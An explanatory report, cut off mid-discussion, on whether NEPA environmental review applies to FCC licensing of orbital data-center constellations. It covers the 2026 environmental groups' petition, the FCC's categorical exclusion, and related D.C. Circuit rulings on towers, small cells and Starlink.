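# Environmental review of orbital data centers: NEPA and the FCC's exclusion of satellite licensing

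## Background: NEPA, satellite licensing and data centers in orbit

An orbital data center is a satellite, or a constellation of satellites operated as one system, that does computing in orbit, mainly for artificial intelligence. In the first half of 2026, four American companies applied to the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses US commercial satellites, for permission to launch more than a million of these satellites. On July 8, three environmental groups, DarkSky International, Environment America and Public Employees for Environmental Responsibility, asked the FCC to study the systems' combined environmental effects before licensing any of them, in their *Petition to Initiate Programmatic Environmental Impact Statement on Orbital Data Center Applications* (2026). They based the petition on the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), the US law that requires federal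 agencies to study significant environmental effects before they act. On September 30, the FCC voted to exempt space activities from NEPA review, as Jewett (2026) reported in *FCC Continues Deregulation Push with Environmental Regulations and More Spectrum*. On November 25, it licensed the largest of the four systems, SpaceX's constellation of up to one million satellites, now called Starmind.

### What NEPA requires

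U.S. Congress' *National Environmental Policy Act of 1969* (1970), or NEPA, became law on January 1, 1970. Its central duty, in section 102, requires a federal agency that proposes a "major Federal action" with significant effects on the human environment to first write a "detailed statement". The statement covers the action's reasonably foreseeable effects, its unavoidable harms, and a reasonable range of alternatives, including doing nothing. While preparing it, the agency must consult other federal agencies with expertise on those effects. It must then make the statement public, along with comments from the agencies that set environmental standards.

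NEPA imposes duties on federal agencies, not companies. Many private projects still come under NEPA because they need a federal permit or license, and the agency's decision to issue one is the "action" that may require a study.

NEPA requires an agency to study environmental effects but does not require it to reach a particular decision afterward. If the FCC found that a constellation would badly damage the ozone layer, it could still license the constellation without violating NEPA, as long as it had examined and disclosed the damage, though other laws might prevent it from doing so. The White House Council on Environmental Quality, which advises the President and the agencies on the act, wrote in *Removal of National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Regulations* (2026) that NEPA "does not mandate particular results or substantive outcomes". The Supreme Court likewise called the act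 "a procedural cross-check, not a substantive roadblock" in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (May 2025).

So the most the petitioners could have won under NEPA was a study and the delay while it was prepared. A study could still help them by putting facts on the public record. An agency that has read about a harm may attach conditions to its approval, or an applicant may change a design to avoid the problem. A court can also send back a decision that an agency made without a required study.

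### The levels of review

How much an agency has to write depends on the action. There are four levels, running from nothing at all to the full statement.

The lowest level is for actions that are not major federal actions, and to these NEPA's duty to study does not apply. The definition is in U.S. Code's *Title 42*: a major federal action is one that the agency carrying it out "determines is subject to substantial Federal control and responsibility". A list of exclusions follows. One of them is easy to picture. When the Small Business Administration guarantees a bank loan to a bakery under its main lending program, it does not have to study the environmental effects of the bakery. Three other exclusions on the list have more to do with satellites:

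- private projects in which federal involvement is minimal and the agency cannot control the outcome;
- decisions in which the agency has no discretion;
- "extraterritorial" decisions, whose effects lie entirely outside the jurisdiction of the United States.

The second possibility is a categorical exclusion. It applies when an action is or may be a major federal action but belongs to a class that the agency has found normally has no significant environmental effect. A typical case at the FCC is a telephone company replacing equipment on an existing tower. An individual project needs no environmental study unless there are extraordinary circumstances, meaning conditions that make a normally harmless kind of action potentially harmful.

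Neither of the first two levels ordinarily produces a study, but they differ when somebody objects. Under the existing procedure described in the FCC's *Modernizing the Commission's National Environmental Policy Act Rules* (2025), a member of the public could file a written petition alleging that a categorically excluded action would have a significant effect. If the responsible staff office agreed that it might, the applicant had to prepare an assessment. Actions outside NEPA can't be challenged this way. For decades the FCC had treated satellite licenses as categorically excluded. Its draft of the September 2026 order moved them to the first level by determining that the launch, deployment and operation of space stations (the FCC's term for satellites) are not major federal actions.

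The third level, the environmental assessment, is for actions that no categorical exclusion covers and that the agency either expects to have no significant effects or is unsure about. It is a public document of at most 75 pages, not counting appendices, used to decide whether a full environmental impact statement is necessary. For example, a company that wants to build a radio tower in a wildlife preserve, one of the sensitive places named in the FCC's rules, drafts an assessment, and FCC staff review it. If they find no significant effect, they issue a "finding of no significant impact" and process the application. If they find a significant effect, the company gets a chance to amend its plans.

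If a significant effect is reasonably foreseeable and the company has not changed the project's design to avoid it, the agency must issue an environmental impact statement, the "detailed statement" required by section 102. The Bureau of Land Management, which manages much of the federal land in the West, completed one in 2024 on future large solar power plants across eleven western states. It was a programmatic review, which studies a group of related actions together so that later studies of individual projects can rely on it. The petitioners wanted this type of review for orbital data centers.

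Congress has limited how much work a review requires. An impact statement may run to 150 pages, or 300 for an action of extraordinary complexity, and the agency normally has two years to finish it. When choosing between an assessment and a statement, an agency may use any reliable data. It does not have to commission new scientific research unless the research is essential to a reasoned choice among alternatives and its cost and duration are reasonable. Because orbital data centers are so new, that provision could determine how much anyone would learn from a review.

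### What changed between 2023 and 2026

Several of these rules are recent. For its first half-century, NEPA did not define "major federal action," and agencies took their definitions largely from the Council on Environmental Quality. The council issued guidelines in 1970 and, after an order from President Carter in 1977, issued regulations in 1978 that agencies treated as binding. The FCC also borrowed from those regulations and never defined "major federal action" in its own rules.

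Congress amended NEPA in the Fiscal Responsibility Act of June 3, 2023. The amendments wrote definitions into the statute, including those of "major Federal action" (with its exclusions), "categorical exclusion" and "programmatic environmental document", and added page limits and deadlines.

The two sides of the satellite dispute describe this law differently. The petitioners say Congress "strengthened and reaffirmed" NEPA in 2023. The council lists Congress among the branches of government that have called for reform of the act, by which it means lighter and faster reviews. The law's text supports each side in part. Congress kept the duty to write a detailed statement and expressly provided for programmatic studies, but it also capped the length of the documents and listed exclusions that agencies can cite when they want to avoid a review.

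On his first day back in office in January 2025, President Trump revoked the Carter order and told the council to propose rescinding its regulations. The council rescinded them in an interim rule of February 25, Council on Environmental Quality's *Removal of National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Regulations* (2025), which took effect on April 11. It reasoned that without the Carter order it might have no authority to bind other agencies. The council received about 108,000 comments, roughly 90,000 of them campaign form letters, and confirmed the withdrawal on January 8, 2026 without changing the rule's text.

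NEPA remained in force, but the common instructions for applying it were gone, so each agency had to fill the gaps with its own procedures. Many agencies had published revised procedures by the middle of 2025. The FCC proposed its version in August 2025, and that proposal led to the vote of September 2026.

The Supreme Court's 2025 *Seven County* decision directed lower courts to give agencies "substantial deference" on how broadly and deeply they study environmental effects. The justices noted that their analysis also holds for the amended statute. An agency that does a thin review is therefore safer in court than it was before 2025. It is a separate legal question whether the same deference protects an agency that does no review because it has placed a whole field of activity outside NEPA.

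### What a satellite license covers

The FCC came to regulate satellites because they use radio. Every satellite needs frequencies to communicate with its operator, and the FCC assigns these to commercial users so that they do not interfere with one another. The agency's tasks in space are allocating frequencies, licensing satellite systems and enforcing the rules on orbital debris, according to Pirate Wires, an online publication that covered the September vote. The debris rules go somewhat beyond radio, requiring applicants to explain how they will avoid collisions and dispose of their satellites when they wear out.

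Under the Communications Act, the FCC decides whether granting a license will serve "the public interest, convenience, and necessity." Congress left these broad terms undefined, and the petitioners argue that studying environmental effects would help the FCC apply them. The agency has lately been narrowing the test in practice. On July 22, 2026, two weeks after the petition, it adopted an overhaul of its satellite rules that replaces Part 25 of its regulations with a new Part 100 (DLA Piper, *FCC overhauls space and satellite licensing process*, 2026). The FCC (2026) said that the new rules set "bright-line criteria" for when an application serves the public interest and reserve more considered review for exceptional circumstances.

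A license also comes with obligations, some of which SpaceX has asked the FCC to waive. According to SpaceX's *Waiver Requests* (2026), an operator of satellites in low orbit ordinarily applies in a "processing round", in which the FCC considers competing systems together so that the first applicant cannot shut out the rest. The operator must deploy half of its satellites within six years of licensing and all of them within nine, and must post a bond that rises from one to five million dollars. These rules exist to stop companies from holding frequencies they do not use.

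SpaceX argued that they made little sense for its data centers, because the satellites would use radio only as a backup. Nearly all traffic would travel by laser to other satellites, including those of Starlink, the company's internet constellation, and from there to the ground. The FCC's authority over the million satellites rests on radio links that SpaceX expects to use very little.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), rather than the FCC, licenses US commercial launches and controlled reentries, such as the return of a capsule. The FCC's heading for satellite applications, "Launch and Operating Authority", can therefore be misleading. Cowboy Space's application, for example, does not cover the rockets the company intends to build, according to ISS Tracker's *Cowboy files plans for up to 20,000 orbital data centers*. The FAA has its own NEPA procedures, which it reissued in June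 2025.

Broadly, the FAA handles a satellite's launch, and the FCC handles its time in orbit and the plan for disposing of it. No other agency licenses satellites' effects on the night sky or the upper atmosphere. In a statement quoted in *FCC Approves Elon Musk's One Million Orbital Data Centers* (Smith, 2026), the American Astronomical Society gave this as a reason for the FCC itself to weigh the interests of astronomy.

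### Data centers in orbit

An orbital data center does the same work as one on the ground, but solar panels power its processors and the heat radiates into space, so it needs no cooling water. Companies argue for orbit mostly by pointing to problems on the ground, where new data centers have run into power shortages and local opposition. In its application to the FCC, quoted in Advanced Television's *Starcloud wants 88,000 satellites* (2026), Starcloud, which was founded in 2024, said that growth on the ground is "already encountering severe roadblocks" and predicted that space will be the cheapest way to deliver computing power this decade.

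The companies want to put data centers in orbit mainly for the sunlight. A satellite in an ordinary low orbit circles the Earth in about an hour and a half and can spend a third of that time in the planet's shadow. To avoid this, the companies want sun-synchronous orbits, which pass near the poles. The plane of a sun-synchronous orbit turns by about one degree a day, matching the Earth's movement around the sun, so the satellite crosses the equator at the same local times all year. In a dawn-dusk orbit, these crossings come at about six in the morning and six in the evening. The satellite then travels along the line between day and night, with the sun always off to one side. The light is "near-constant" rather than constant because satellites in the lower dawn-dusk orbits still pass briefly through the Earth's shadow on each circuit for about three months of the year, around one of the solstices.

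The petition names four applications. The figures below come from it and from the FCC's public notices.

| Applicant | System | Filed in 2026 | Satellites (maximum) | Altitude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpaceX | Orbital Data Center system, later Starmind | January 30 | 1,000,000 | 500–2,000 km |
| Starcloud | Orbital Datacenter System | February 4 | 88,000 | 600–850 km |
| Blue Origin | Project Sunrise | March 19 | 51,600 | 500–1,800 km |
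| Cowboy Space | Stampede | May 11 | 20,000 | 700–1,000 km |

SpaceX asked for the widest range of orbits. The FCC's *Space Bureau Accepts for Filing SpaceX's Application for Orbital Data Centers* (2026) lists sun-synchronous orbits and others inclined at 30 degrees to the equator, which do pass through the Earth's shadow. The company planned several versions of the satellite but gave few details about them. Szondy (2026), in *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation*, reports that the license SpaceX received in November is narrower than its request, with an altitude ceiling of 1,002 km, and that the satellites measure 70 to 75 meters.

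Blue Origin, Jeff Bezos's space company, would arrange its satellites in orbital planes of roughly 300 to 1,000 each, according to the April 17 notice in the FCC's *Applications Accepted for Filing* (2026). Cowboy Space, founded by a co-founder of the stock-trading service Robinhood, is the only one of the four companies whose notice specifies dawn-dusk orbits. Cowboy Space told the FCC in a presentation that each satellite would carry one megawatt of computing hardware. A constellation of 20,000 satellites would therefore carry 20 gigawatts. The company hopes to launch the first satellites in 2028.

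The four applications together propose 1,159,600 satellites, about 77 times the number in orbit in 2026. The petitioners estimate that number at about 15,000, roughly half of them launched in the previous five years. Broadband Breakfast's *SpaceX Seeks FCC Approval For One Million Satellites in Space* (2026) gives the European Space Agency's February count as 16,910, which is probably higher because it includes satellites that no longer work. SpaceX accounts for most of the proposed total, but the other three companies' applications alone add up to more than ten times the petitioners' count.

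These numbers are maximums, and a company may build far fewer satellites than its license allows. But satellites wear out, so a full constellation would need constant replacement. DarkSky International, which campaigns against light pollution, assumed that SpaceX's satellites would last five years on average. At that rate, keeping a million in orbit would mean launching 200,000 replacements a year while the same number of old satellites fell back into the atmosphere.

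## What the July 2026 petition asks for

Earthjustice, a nonprofit environmental law organization, filed the petition on July 8, 2026, on behalf of DarkSky International, Environment America, and Public Employees for Environmental Responsibility (PEER). Two of its attorneys, Jan Hasselman and Scott Stern, signed it. Environment America is a federation of state environmental groups, and PEER works with government employees on environmental issues.

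Two of the three groups had already spent the spring objecting to individual applications. DarkSky had filed against SpaceX, Blue Origin and Starcloud. PEER had concentrated on whether NEPA applied to SpaceX's system, a question that Whitehouse, Fitzgerland and Bear (2026) took up in *Comment* on March 6. Dinah Bear is a former general counsel of the Council on Environmental Quality. SpaceX told the FCC that PEER wanted the agency to waste "its limited resources on a review" and then deny the application. PEER answered in its *Reply to Consolidated Opposition to Petitions and Response to comments* (2026) that it had taken no position on approval or denial and was asking for at least an environmental assessment. The July filing covered all four applications and demanded the most thorough study that NEPA provides for.

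### The demand

The petitioners want the FCC to prepare one programmatic environmental impact statement on satellite-based data centers, and to license none of these systems until the statement is complete. The study would cover the four pending systems, compare them with smaller constellations and other orbits, and examine possible license conditions. It would also include "similar projects to be filed hereafter". Google, for example, is reportedly developing a system called Project Suncatcher and hopes to launch a prototype around 2027. The petitioners say the FCC must add Suncatcher to the study if Google applies for a license.

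The petitioners also want the study to include Reflect Orbital, which has no plans for data centers. The company wants to put mirrors in orbit that direct sunlight to chosen places on the ground. It had applied to launch one test satellite, with a mirror almost 60 feet wide, but it aims to have 50,000 satellites by 2035, and the petitioners want the study to count all of them. They justify this by the speed and size of the company's plans. Including Reflect Orbital fits a little awkwardly with the rest of their case, which groups the four applicants partly because they are all trying to do the same thing.

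The FCC licensed SpaceX's constellation in November without a pause or an environmental review. *Environmental Advocates, Astronomers Denounce FCC Approval of SpaceX's 1 Million Data Center* (Common Dreams, 2026) reports protests against the decision.

### Three legal forms

In the opening paragraph, the petitioners make their request under three separate procedures. The most general is the right to petition an agency under the Administrative Procedure Act, the law on how federal agencies make decisions. The petitioners say that a filing under section 553(e) of that act requires a formal response within a "reasonable time", though the FCC could still deny the request. Section 553(e) concerns petitions to issue, amend or repeal a rule. The petitioners were asking for a study, so the FCC had some room to argue that the section did not apply.

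The petitioners also used FCC rule 1.1307(c), the existing procedure for objecting to a categorical exclusion. If FCC staff agree that the effects may be significant, the rule requires only an environmental assessment, which is much less extensive than a programmatic statement. The petitioners argue that the FCC should skip the assessment because the evidence of harm is already strong enough to require the programmatic statement. They had a precedent for using the rule this way in *American Bird Conservancy v. FCC* (2008), in which the federal appeals court in Washington found that the FCC had unlawfully dismissed a similar petition about communications towers and migratory birds.

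Finally, "in addition, or in the alternative", they asked the FCC to treat the document as a petition to deny every application it named until the agency had complied with NEPA. PEER, which had previously taken no position on SpaceX's license, now opposed it, at least for the time being. Petitions to deny are a common way to fight a license at the FCC. Competitors use them too, as Amazon did against SpaceX's data centers. Because a petition to deny targets particular applications, the FCC has to address it when it rules on them. But this one came late for SpaceX's system, the largest, because the FCC had set a deadline of March 6 for petitions on that application, four months before Earthjustice filed.

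The petitioners do not explain why they combined the three procedures, but the likely reason is that each could fail in a different way. An agency can take a long time to act on a general petition, and it can dismiss a petition to deny that is filed late. The request under rule 1.1307(c) would not help against later applications once the FCC placed space operations outside NEPA altogether, as it was already proposing to do.

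In the same paragraph, the petitioners also asked the FCC to put their petition and all related materials into the administrative record of each project. A court reviewing an agency's decision normally looks only at the record the agency had before it. Having their evidence in that record could therefore allow a judge to consider it even if the FCC rejected the petition in all three forms.

### The argument in five premises

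The petitioners conclude that it would be unlawful for the FCC not to prepare a programmatic statement. They rely on five premises:

1. Licensing these systems is a major federal action. The petitioners cite a 2025 case against the FAA, in which a federal district court in Washington described the granting of a license as a major action under NEPA.

2. The effects reach the United States. The petitioners list many effects inside US jurisdiction, from a brighter night sky to falling debris, and say that the extraterritorial exclusion therefore does not apply. They add that if the projects really were outside US jurisdiction, the FCC could not regulate them at all.

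3. The categorical exclusion does not fit. It presumes that the excluded actions have no significant effect "individually and cumulatively", which the petitioners say cannot be true of more than a million satellites. They also argue that the constellations would affect places and species that call for closer study under the FCC's own rules, such as wilderness areas, endangered species and Indian religious sites.

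4. The FCC must study the proposals together. In *Kleppe v. Sierra Club* (1976), the Supreme Court said that an agency with several related proposals before it must consider their consequences together if their effects would accumulate. The petitioners say that this describes the four data-center applications, which were all pending at the same time and would add to the same light, pollution and debris.

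5. The FCC cannot decide whether the licenses serve the public interest without the study. Courts require the agency to explain that decision reasonably, and the petitioners say that the applications are so vague that a programmatic statement is the "best and potentially only way" to make it.

To show that the FCC must conduct a study, the petitioners have to establish that licensing is a major federal action, that some of the effects reach the United States, and that the categorical exclusion does not apply. Their argument for studying the proposals together affects only the kind of review required. If that argument fails, the FCC might still have to study the four proposals separately, but it would not have to conduct a programmatic review.

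The public-interest argument rests on the Communications Act, not NEPA, so it does not automatically fail if the FCC excludes satellite licensing from NEPA review. The petitioners cite *Environmental Health Trust v. FCC* (2021), in which the appeals court in Washington faulted the agency for not responding to evidence in its record. By that reasoning, the FCC would have to address serious evidence of environmental harm before finding that a license serves the public interest, even if NEPA did not apply. It is less clear that the FCC would have to do so in an environmental impact statement, since the requirement to prepare one comes from NEPA.

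The petitioners mostly cite the applications to support their claim that the applications are vague. Cowboy Space's application has two sentences on protecting astronomy from its satellites, and Blue Origin's has three. Starcloud promises "established brightness mitigation measures" without describing them, and SpaceX mentions in passing that it is developing such measures. The petitioners say that when critics asked for details, SpaceX and Blue Origin only repeated their commitments.

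The petitioners also quote comments from NASA, which told the FCC in March that SpaceX had given minimal details on how many satellites would burn up in the atmosphere and how many would move to higher orbits for disposal. NASA also complained of missing information from Blue Origin and Starcloud. The quoted comments are about debris and the safety of space missions rather than NEPA. But the missing information also leaves a gap in the environmental record, because nobody can estimate how much metal a constellation will leave in the upper atmosphere without knowing how many of its satellites will burn up there.

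### Would one review save time?

The petitioners also argue that a programmatic statement would help the companies. The FCC could study common questions once, such as the effect of reentries on the ozone layer, and limit each later review to issues specific to that project. As an example, they cite the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration's 2015 study of coastal and marine habitat restoration, which simplified the reviews of specific projects.

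Other agencies could use the same document. The petitioners name the FAA, NASA, and the departments of Defense, Energy, Commerce and State among those involved in commercial space activities. They admit that coordinating all of them "might seem daunting", but expect it to significantly speed up decisions on individual applications across the government.

The petitioners do not estimate how much time anyone would save. One shared study would probably take less time than four separate ones, but the FCC was not requiring any studies. An impact statement can normally take up to two years, so the petition meant a delay for the four companies that had already applied. The savings would go mainly to companies that applied later, and only if the FCC would otherwise have had to review each of their systems from scratch. The four applicants might have gained some legal security, since opponents could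 no longer attack their licenses for lacking a study.

### First reactions

In Earthjustice's *Coalition Calls for Rigorous Federal Review of Space-Based Data Center Proposals*, which promoted the petition, Hasselman said, "If we have to sue so that they comply, we will." Tim Whitehouse, PEER's executive director, called it "reckless" to allow a million orbiting data centers without an environmental review.

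Much of the early coverage emphasized the pause more than the study, as in IET's *Environmental groups demand freeze on orbital data centre proposals*. The Register, a technology news site, wrote that the groups wanted the FCC "to slam the brakes", according to the excerpt in Slashdot's *Orbital Datacenter Plans Need an Environmental Review, FCC Told*. It also noted that the filing targeted the whole sector rather than any single company.

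The FCC did not respond to Hiar's request for comment for *Billionaires want data centers in space* (2026). *'Reckless' space-based data centers lack environmental review, drawing criticism* (Gohd, 2026) quotes the coalition at length but none of the applicants. SpaceX had already argued against a NEPA review in March, in its *Consolidated Opposition to Petitions and Response to Comments* (2026).

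On July 9, one day after the petition, the FCC's Space Bureau licensed Reflect Orbital's test satellite, Earendil-1, with conditions. The bureau is the staff office that decides most satellite applications. According to PEER, it found that the satellite fell outside NEPA's review requirements. The decision was not a reply to the petition and covered only one satellite, but it gave an indication of the FCC's thinking, because the satellite was the first of a constellation that the petitioners wanted in their study. The three petitioners and the American Bird Conservancy, again represented by Earthjustice, asked the FCC to reverse the decision.

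The law firm Morgan Lewis, which is outside the dispute, noted in August that environmental groups had already tried and failed to get additional reviews of large constellations. In *Orbital Data Centers Could Put National Environmental Policy Act to the Test* (2026), its attorneys wrote that the new applications differed mainly in scale. They did not predict that the petition would succeed, but they thought it put pressure on the FCC's pending proposal to exclude space operations from NEPA, because the agency had justified that proposal by saying that all the effects occur outside US jurisdiction.

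Morgan Lewis expected a court case to depend on three questions. Two correspond to premises in the petition: whether a satellite license requires environmental review at all, and whether NEPA can apply to a decision that authorizes activity in space. The third is which effects are connected closely enough to the FCC's decision that the FCC, rather than another agency, must consider them. Rocket exhaust is the obvious difficulty, because the FAA licenses the launches. In a footnote, the petitioners acknowledge the FAA's primary authority over launches but argue that the FCC should count the exhaust anyway, since launches and reentries release similar pollutants and the effects add up.

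## How the FCC's categorical exclusion worked and how it fared in court

The FCC adopted its categorical exclusion in 1986, when no company was proposing to launch thousands of satellites. It did so to align its procedures with the Council on Environmental Quality's 1978 regulations. The FCC had determined that the telecommunications industry does not generally raise environmental concerns, according to the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *NEPA — Federal Communications Commission (FCC)* (2018).

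The exclusion, in section 1.1306 of the FCC's rules, applied to FCC actions in general, which the agency "deemed individually and cumulatively to have no significant effect" on the environment. (The FCC has since removed the word "cumulatively".) The exclusion covered new facilities as well as minor and major changes to existing ones, so the FCC presumed that neither replacing an antenna nor launching a satellite constellation required environmental study.

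An agency is supposed to have grounds for such a presumption. Judge Pillard wrote in *United Keetoowah Band of Cherokee Indians in Oklahoma v. Federal Communications Commission* (2019) that, to create an exclusion under the council's regulations, an agency had to take public comment, make findings about the effects, get the council's approval, and give outsiders a way to ask for more review in unusual cases. The FCC's finding covered an entire industry as it stood in 1986. In 2022, congressional auditors criticized the FCC for not explaining why the exclusion still suited large constellations.

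### The exceptions

The FCC could have named some actions that always need a full impact statement. It had set aside section 1.1305 for them, but it listed none there, because it had reviewed representative actions and "found no common pattern", as the eCFR's *Actions which normally will have a significant impact upon the environment* records. (The eCFR is the government's online edition of its regulations.)

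That left section 1.1307, which lists the cases that call for an environmental assessment. In the version in force in June 2026, reproduced in the eCFR's *Actions that may have a significant environmental effect*, an applicant had to prepare one for facilities that:

- would be in an officially designated wilderness area;
- would be in an officially designated wildlife preserve;
- may affect endangered or threatened species or their critical habitat;
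- would harm places listed, or eligible for listing, in the National Register of Historic Places;
- may affect Indian religious sites;
- would be in a floodplain, unless they are at least one foot above the expected flood level;
- would significantly change the surface of the land, for example through deforestation or the filling of a wetland;
- are towers with high-intensity white lights in a residential neighborhood.

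Most of the exceptions to the exclusion concern problems at a building site, such as building in a floodplain or draining a wetland, which do not arise when a satellite is in orbit. The only exception about light concerns lamps on towers near homes. The list does not include sunlight reflecting off satellites or the metal they leave in the upper atmosphere when they burn up.

Section 1.1307(b) adds one more exception, for transmitters that expose people to too much radio energy. This exception fits satellites poorly. Between 1.5 and 100 gigahertz, a transmitter is exempt from routine evaluation if its effective radiated power in watts is no more than 19.2 times the square of its distance in meters from the nearest person. An antenna ten meters away can radiate up to 1,920 watts without routine evaluation. For a satellite 500 kilometers up, the lowest altitude SpaceX requested, the threshold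 is 4.8 trillion watts.

The petitioners nevertheless argue that the list covers the data-center constellations. Their argument is strongest for the exceptions that depend on a facility's effects. A facility that "may affect" a protected species or an Indian religious site needs an assessment wherever it is, so a constellation that brightened the night sky enough to disturb migrating birds could need one. The petitioners also cite the exceptions for wilderness areas and wildlife preserves, but that argument is harder to defend because those exceptions apply only to facilities "to be located" there.

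In its 2025 proposal, the FCC acknowledged that its NEPA rules "do not include any provisions specific to satellite networks". It then discussed earth stations, the ground antennas that communicate with satellites. Like other radio stations on land, earth stations can affect the environment around them, so the list makes sense for them.

### Who decided whether to do a study

The FCC said it relied on the companies it regulates "to make the initial evaluation" of environmental effects. It published a checklist for this purpose on its web page about siting towers and antennas. An applicant that found that nothing on the list applied did not have to write an assessment.

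This arrangement let the applicant, the party with the most to lose from a study, decide first whether one was needed. The FCC staff office handling the application could overrule that decision and require an assessment, either on its own initiative under section 1.1307(d) or in response to an outsider's petition under section 1.1307(c).

Under section 1.1307(c), the petitioner had to allege that the action "will have a significant environmental effect", but the staff had to require an assessment if they found only that it "may" have one. This difference in wording is important for the court cases.

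Assessments were rare even for towers, which the list was written for. The FCC's figures show 51 assessments for 6,452 tower registrations over six months, or about 0.8 percent. The FCC has never prepared an environmental impact statement. These low numbers could mean either that most towers are harmless, as the FCC assumed in 1986, or that applicants and staff seldom looked for harm.

### SpaceX's application under the old rules

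SpaceX's application of January 30, 2026, for up to a million satellites shows how the procedure worked for a constellation:

1. Granting a license is an FCC action, so section 1.1306 excluded it unless one of the exceptions applied.

2. SpaceX compared its system with the list in section 1.1307. Since the satellites would not be on land, it could conclude that no exception applied and submit no assessment.

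3. The Space Bureau could still have required an assessment on its own initiative.

4. The FCC put the application out for comment, and outsiders could try to rebut the exclusion. The application drew well over a thousand public comments, among them PEER's request for an assessment.

5. The staff then had to decide whether the constellation might have a significant effect. If they thought so, SpaceX would have had to write an assessment. To avoid a full impact statement after that, it could have accepted conditions or changed its plans, for example by proposing fewer satellites.

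6. If the staff saw no possible significant effect, the FCC could grant the license and explain why it had refused the study. Opponents could then take the license to court.

The number of satellites made no difference in the first two steps, because Section 1.1307 has no threshold above which an applicant must do a study. The FCC considered size only if its staff or an outsider raised it.

In practice, the strength of the exclusion depended on the FCC's reasons for denying a petition under section 1.1307(c). Courts have examined those reasons for both towers and satellites. All four cases below went to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington.

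### Towers and migratory birds

In August 2002, the American Bird Conservancy and the Forest Conservation Council asked the FCC for a programmatic impact statement on past, present and reasonably foreseeable communications towers along the Gulf Coast, because migrating birds were flying into the towers. Environmental groups estimated that towers killed 4 million to 50 million birds a year nationwide. Industry groups called that an exaggeration.

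The FCC opened a nationwide inquiry into the problem and received more than 250 comments, but it did not rule on the petition. In 2005 the groups asked the D.C. Circuit to order the agency to act. Five days after the court heard the case, the FCC denied the request for a study, saying the groups had not provided specific evidence of the towers' impact and that scientists disagreed about that impact.

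The groups sued again and won, by two votes to one, in the D.C. Circuit's *American Bird Conservancy, Inc. v. Federal Communications Commission* (2008). The FCC had faulted them for not showing that the population of any bird species had declined. The majority held that this demanded too much, because the rule required an assessment whenever an action "may" have a significant effect. It also rejected the argument about scientific disagreement, reasoning that conflicting studies of how many birds the towers killed suggested that the effect might well be significant. Waiting for certainty, it said, would defeat the purpose of NEPA, which is to make agencies predict effects before they act.

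The court held that the FCC had to complete at least an assessment before refusing to prepare a programmatic statement, but it did not order the statement itself. It also told the FCC to fix its public notices. The agency had been announcing tower applications only after approving them, so nobody could ask for a study in time.

Judge Brett Kavanaugh, who now sits on the Supreme Court, dissented. He would have dismissed the case as premature because the nationwide inquiry was still going on. He pointed out in a footnote that the FCC's rules required a full impact statement only if an action "will have" a significant effect, and that the majority had not struck down this stricter test.

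The FCC adopted its response in December 2011, more than nine years after the original petition. It required an assessment for any proposed tower over 450 feet until it completed a programmatic environmental analysis. It also arranged for the public to get advance notice of new towers.

The 2008 decision is the satellite petitioners' best precedent. By its reasoning, gaps and conflicts in the science on satellite reentries are grounds for requiring an assessment, not for refusing one. Its weakness is that the judges did not have to decide whether a single petition can cover a group of licenses. Section 1.1307(c) refers to "a particular action", and the bird groups had filed one petition about an entire region's towers, but the FCC conceded that the section applied. The FCC could contest that point in a case about four constellations.

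### Small cells

The *United Keetoowah* case arose from a March 2018 order in which the FCC exempted most "small cells" from review under both NEPA and the National Historic Preservation Act. Small cells are small antennas placed close together, and companies were planning to install hundreds of thousands of them for 5G phone service. The FCC argued that the law did not require these reviews, that they would slow down 5G, and that they cost more than they were worth. Two of the five commissioners dissented. Indian tribes, historic preservation groups and the Natural Resources Defense Council challenged the order.

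In August 2019 the court struck down the exemption. Pillard, writing for the court, found that the FCC had "failed to justify its confidence" that small cells posed little or no risk, given "the vast number of proposed deployments". Many of the antennas would also need new structures. The exemption mattered most for these antennas, because the FCC already excluded most antennas on existing structures from individual review.

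The court held that the FCC had not adequately considered the possible harms of ending the reviews of small cells, or the benefits of keeping them, when it decided what was in the public interest. The court did not decide whether NEPA applied to small cells, so an agency can lose this kind of case even if its reading of NEPA is correct.

The parallel with satellites is imperfect because the public-interest provision in the case concerns construction permits for radio stations, and the tribes had particular rights to consultation under the preservation law. The FCC could not rely on the small size of each antenna without addressing the effects of hundreds of thousands of them, and that reasoning is easier to apply to satellites. But the decision was about a rule that removed a class of facilities from review, so it is more relevant to the FCC's September 2026 vote than to the license for any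 one constellation.

### Starlink in court

The dispute over satellites began with Starlink. The FCC first licensed the constellation in 2018, for 4,425 satellites, and in 2021 it let SpaceX move about 2,800 of them to lower orbits. Opponents wanted an environmental assessment of that change. In the early Starlink cases, opponents objected to pollution from launches and reentries, sunlight reflecting off the satellites, and debris from collisions. The FCC addressed the environmental objections in 21 paragraphs of its 2021 order and concluded that no assessment was necessary.

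Viasat, a competing satellite internet company, challenged the order in court. In *Viasat v. FCC* (2022), the court left the license decision in place without deciding whether the FCC should have required an environmental assessment, because Viasat lacked standing, the right to bring the claim. Viasat argued that Starlink satellites might collide with its own, which the court found too speculative. It also argued that the license would hurt its business, but competitive harm is not among the environmental interests NEPA protects. The Balance Group, an environmental organization that had joined the challenge, also failed to establish standing.

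By then SpaceX had applied for a second generation of Starlink, with 29,988 satellites. Later in 2022 the FCC licensed 7,500 of them, again without an assessment. This time the International Dark-Sky Association, now called DarkSky International, sued. It lost in July 2024 in *International Dark-Sky Association, Inc. v. FCC*, a unanimous decision written by Judge Rao (2024).

DarkSky did win on standing. One of its members, the astronomy professor James Lowenthal, described how light pollution interfered with research, teaching and personal stargazing. Another, Diana Umpierre, said the lack of an assessment made it harder to educate the public about the satellites. The court accepted that stargazers and astronomers "use" the sky, much as other environmental plaintiffs use a forest or a river. DarkSky also didn't have to prove that a study would have changed the FCC's decision, only that it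 could have.

On the merits, the judges began with the exclusion. It covered the license, so SpaceX needed an environmental assessment only if the FCC determined that the satellites might have a significant effect. The judges asked whether the FCC had reasonably decided that they would not. DarkSky made three arguments.

The first argument was that the FCC had brushed aside DarkSky's report on the damage that the satellites could do to the atmosphere and the night sky. On the atmosphere, the FCC had relied instead on two studies by the European Space Agency, which it called "the most relevant evidence in the record" because they dealt specifically with reentering spacecraft. It gave DarkSky's report less weight because the report emphasized how little scientists knew about emissions from constellations, and because it assessed all 29,988 satellites, about four times as many as the license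 allowed. The court found this explanation adequate.

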